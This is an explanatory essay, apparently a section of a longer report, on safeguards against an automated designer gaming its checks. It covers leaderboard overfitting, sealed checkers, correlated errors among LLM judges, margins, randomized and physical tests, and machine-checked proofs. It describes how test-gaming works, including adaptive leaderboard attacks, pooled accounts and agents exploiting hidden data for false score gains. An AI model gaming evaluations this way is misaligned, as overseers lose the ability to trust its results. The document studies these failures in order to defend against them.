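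Under the Ladder, an entrant learns very little from coin-toss sheets. Each record is harder to beat than the last, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the displayed score is at most of the order of (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, however the entrant chooses the submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by about ten, but raises the bound on the Ladder's error by only about 26%. No rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/2</sup>.

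"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also rescored 1,785 usable submissions from a real Kaggle competition, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed, so the rule would have done little harm to honest entrants there.

It has several weaknesses, the first being that it can be gamed when the test set is small. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, simulated a medical prediction contest with 120 cases, about 40 of them on the leaderboard, and 1,000 measurements per case. None of the measurements was related to the outcome. The attacker submitted 1,000 predictions, each based on one measurement, and noted which one caused the last jump in the displayed score. The attacker kept that measurement, tried adding each of the others to it, and continued this way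 for ten rounds. The displayed error fell to about 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1, while the true error should have stayed near 1. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues proposed blurring the displayed score by averaging it over random resamplings of the test cases.

That attack needs nearly 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would stop it. But Chaibub Neto and colleagues dislike strict limits because such limits also keep honest entrants from refining their work.

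Zheng found that an entrant can climb the leaderboard in the version without a preset margin by swapping two answers at a time. He also showed that the Ladder's protection weakens when one entrant holds several accounts and disappears if every submission comes from a new one. A firm creates the same problem if it runs twenty copies of its designer and pools their results. Zheng estimates that a leaderboard needs about 1,000 test cases to be accurate to 0.1 and about a million to be accurate to 0.01.

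For the office floor, a pass/fail verdict, with the project ending as soon as a layout passes, reveals less than the Ladder would. The Ladder would be useful if the firm wanted to give the designer more guidance, such as telling it when a layout got people out clearly faster than its best so far. But the Ladder can't fix a gap in the test. For example, if no simulated fire ever starts beside the stairs, placing the two staircases together may look like a clear improvement every time.

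### How much overfitting happens in practice

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting from reuse of the test set. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. An entrant who had overfitted the public part would do worse on the private one. Early researchers had expected severe overfitting in real competitions, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to it.

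In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, public and private scores matched closely overall, even though some competitions received as many as 35,000 submissions. Among the best entries, the two scores usually differed by less than one percentage point. The competitions with larger differences mostly had very small test sets, such as one with 90 public cases, or had not divided the cases at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test cases.

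Later studies mostly found the same. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed many automated searches for the best settings of a learning program and found no such overfitting in about 60% of them. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings by their scores on the final test. This inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 main comparisons the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The models' rankings barely changed. However, each search tried only 30 random settings, which puts much less pressure on the test than an attack would.

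Bertran and colleagues suggest that these results arise because a successful machine-learning strategy usually consists of a few familiar choices. It therefore fits into a 32-token note, which has little room for the quirks of one test set. This explanation fails when an agent sets out to exploit the test. When the researchers gave agents the hidden data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score at 38 of 102 stages was more than 10% better than on fresh data. New agents given a 128-token summary could not reproduce any of those 38 false gains.

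The Kaggle results suggest that a designer looking for honest improvements could use a large test many times without much harm. They are less reassuring for a fire test with only a handful of cases. They also measure only overfitting to a sample. Kaggle's public and private questions come from the same source, so exploiting a fault common to both would raise both scores equally. A short summary exposed the agents' false gains, but it would not expose a gap in the checker, because an instruction that exploits the gap, such as "widen the corridor only at the doorways", fits easily into 128 tokens.

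### A sealed checker

A sealed checker, whose verdicts never reach the designer, tests finished layouts that the first checker has passed. In the example with 10,000 layouts, 95 sound and 198 unsound ones reach this stage. If the sealed checker also passes 95% of sound layouts and 2% of unsound ones, and its errors are independent of the first checker's, it passes 90 of the sound layouts and four of the unsound ones, so about 96% of the accepted layouts are sound.

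The result depends heavily on how many of the first checker's false passes also fool the sealed one.

| Share of the 198 false passes that also pass the sealed checker | Sound layouts accepted | Unsound layouts accepted | Share of accepted layouts that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| 20% | 90 | 40 | 70% |
| 50% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 80% | 90 | 158 | 36% |

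With an 80% overlap, the firm pays for a second review that raises the share of sound layouts only from 32% to 36%. All these figures assume that the firm doesn't then choose the cheapest layout. Doing so would lower them again.

Independent errors are hard to obtain. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to the engineer Ganssle's blog, 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same program, which then went through a million tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that no experiment can justify the assumption for extremely reliable software.

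Language models share mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models gave about as much evidence as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove the shared errors.

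Buying the second checker from another company may achieve little. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared two large models from different families and found that they gave the same wrong answer on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do, so a firm that picks the two most accurate checkers may get two that make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

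Checkers that apply the building code correctly will all miss faults the code doesn't cover, so their errors on those faults overlap completely. If half of the 198 false passes have only such faults, every one of these checkers will pass those 99 layouts, and the sound share can't rise much above 48%. The sealed checker should therefore use other evidence, such as a fire engineer's judgement or an evacuation simulation built for the purpose. The firm can estimate the overlap by having experts examine a sample of layouts that passed the first checker.

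A sealed checker stays sealed only if its rejections have no effect on later designs. Even with independent errors, it rejects about two in three of the layouts that reach it, so the firm will often want to run the designer again. If the new run starts from the same state, this is resampling and the percentages in the table still hold. But an engineer who has seen several rejections will probably change the designer before the next run and keep whichever change precedes a pass. After enough rounds, the sealed checker's verdicts will have guided the search much as the first checker's did, only more slowly. If this raised the share of false passes that the sealed checker misses from 2% to 20%, the sound share would fall from 96% to 70%.

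The firm can slow this down by setting a separate limit on sealed verdicts, perhaps one or two per project, after which a human architect takes over. It can also keep the people who read the sealed reports away from the designer, and replace the sealed checker from time to time. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that ignoring failures wastes the information in them, and suggests using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which methods work. A firm could do that with a practice site and a separate checker. The same post warns that organisations will discard only so many expensive attempts before giving up on a method. Sealed rejections help only if the firm acts on them, even when it is short of time.

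### Safety margins

A checker can apply stricter limits than the code. If the code requires corridors at least 44 inches wide and the checker requires 48, an illegal corridor will still fail when the checker overmeasures it by up to four inches. The margin also allows for differences between the drawing and the finished building.

The right size for the margin depends on what could go wrong. The two-flange column described earlier could lose 42% of its strength once one flange rippled. To carry 100 tonnes in that state, it would need calculated buckling loads of about 172 tonnes, or about 245 if both flanges rippled. If both buckling checks have the same margin, an optimiser can still trim the column to both limits at once, which leaves it sensitive to imperfections. A larger margin against rippling than against bowing would keep the two limits apart.

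A margin also hides the legal limit from the designer. If the firm enforces 1,200 mm instead of 1,118 mm (44 inches), a designer that works out the enforced limit learns a round metric number, which doesn't suggest a country that builds in inches. In a corridor 30 metres long, the extra width takes up about 2.5 square metres of floor. However, margins protect only the quantities the firm applies them to, so widening corridors doesn't prevent the designer from placing two staircases side by side.

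### Varied and unannounced tests

A designer can fit its work to a test that never changes. Suppose a corridor is too narrow along a tenth of its length, but wide enough at the doorways where the checker measures. Measuring at five random points instead would catch the narrow stretch 41% of the time, and measuring at 20 would catch it 88%.

Random tests allow a designer to resubmit a failed layout and pass by chance. With five random points, the narrow corridor has a 93% chance of passing at least once in three submissions. The checker should use the same points whenever a layout is resubmitted, or refuse to test it twice. Slightly altered copies can get around both rules, so a query budget is still useful. Randomness does reduce leakage a little, because a noisy verdict reveals less about the limit.

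Varying the tests may not be enough. After Ofria changed his test inputs, some of his digital organisms still passed by luck, and he had to measure them in their normal environment. The office ventilation controller that cuts the air supply while people are at work should also be tested in normal use. If people occupy the building for 50 of the 168 hours in a week, an inspection at a random hour has a 30% chance of catching the fault, while an unannounced inspection during working hours would catch it every time.

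### Physical tests

Measuring a real object avoids simulator errors like the one that Feldt's aircraft-braking search exploited. A physical test is also a good sealed check when the designer and the first checker use the same engineering software, because errors in that software do not affect how a real fire behaves.

The firm can't burn down an office to test its layout, but it can test parts such as a wall, a door or a smoke vent, and hold an evacuation drill before people move in. A failure found that late is expensive to correct, which is a reason to keep physical tests for designs that have passed everything else. The tested object must also match what the firm builds, so someone has to compare the two to catch additions like the boards in Celotex's wall. Testing several examples under different conditions would catch designs as sensitive as Thompson's evolved circuit.

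Physical test results are unusually safe to share with the designer. The temperature behind a burning panel, for example, reveals very little about inspectors, so the firm could let the designer see the full measurements from a development test. If the pass mark comes from a regulation, the firm should keep it hidden. Any test whose results the designer sees counts as feedback, so the firm needs a different test for its sealed check.

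### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that model. A small program can check the proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the person or system that wrote it.

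For the office, the specification might say that if fire blocks any one room or stretch of corridor, every desk must still have a clear route to a staircase. If there are 40 such spaces, the proof has to cover all 40 cases, and a layout that fails any of them can't pass. This brings the false-pass rate for that fault in the soundness formula close to zero, so a longer search by the designer does no harm there.

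The proof covers only the faults that the specification includes. Two staircases side by side may satisfy the rule above, which blocks only one space at a time, even though smoke from a real fire could fill both. If the model assumed flat plates, a proof that the two-flange column carries 100 tonnes would be correct, but the column would still fail. The building model can also be wrong, as it was when a thickness was stored under the wrong label.

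AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, so using proof takes less work. But people still have to define an "adequate" escape route before anything can be proved about it.

Proofs can also increase leakage. If the designer has to prove that its own layout complies, it needs the full specification, which contains the rules. The firm can avoid this by having a separate system write the proof and returning only a verdict to the designer. For properties that depend only on physics, such as whether a beam carries its load, the designer can have the specification and write the proof itself.

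The table compares the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Effect on leakage | Effect on gaming | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query budget | Caps it at one bit per verdict, and far lower if the project ends at the first pass | Limits learned evasion, but not false passes found by chance | More projects end without a design |
| Erasing memory | Stops it building up between projects | Stops the designer collecting gaps | Every project starts again, and a short note can undo it |
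| The Ladder | Hides small changes in score | Limits overfitting to a sample of cases | Weak with small tests or pooled copies, and no help with gaps |
| Sealed checker | None from its own verdicts if they stay sealed | Strong if its errors are independent, weak if they overlap | Many rejections, and repeated reruns turn it into feedback |
| Safety margins | Hide the legal limit | Cover small errors in known quantities | Space and material, and no help with missing rules |
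| Varied tests | Make each verdict slightly less informative | Make a fixed test harder to exploit | More testing, and repeat submissions can succeed by luck |
| Physical tests | Little, if the designer sees measurements without the legal pass mark | Expose errors in simulators | Expensive and late, and the tested object may differ from the one built |
| Machine-checked proofs | None beyond the verdict if a separate system writes them, high if the designer needs the rules | Remove errors of checking for the properties they cover | Errors in the specification or the building model remain |
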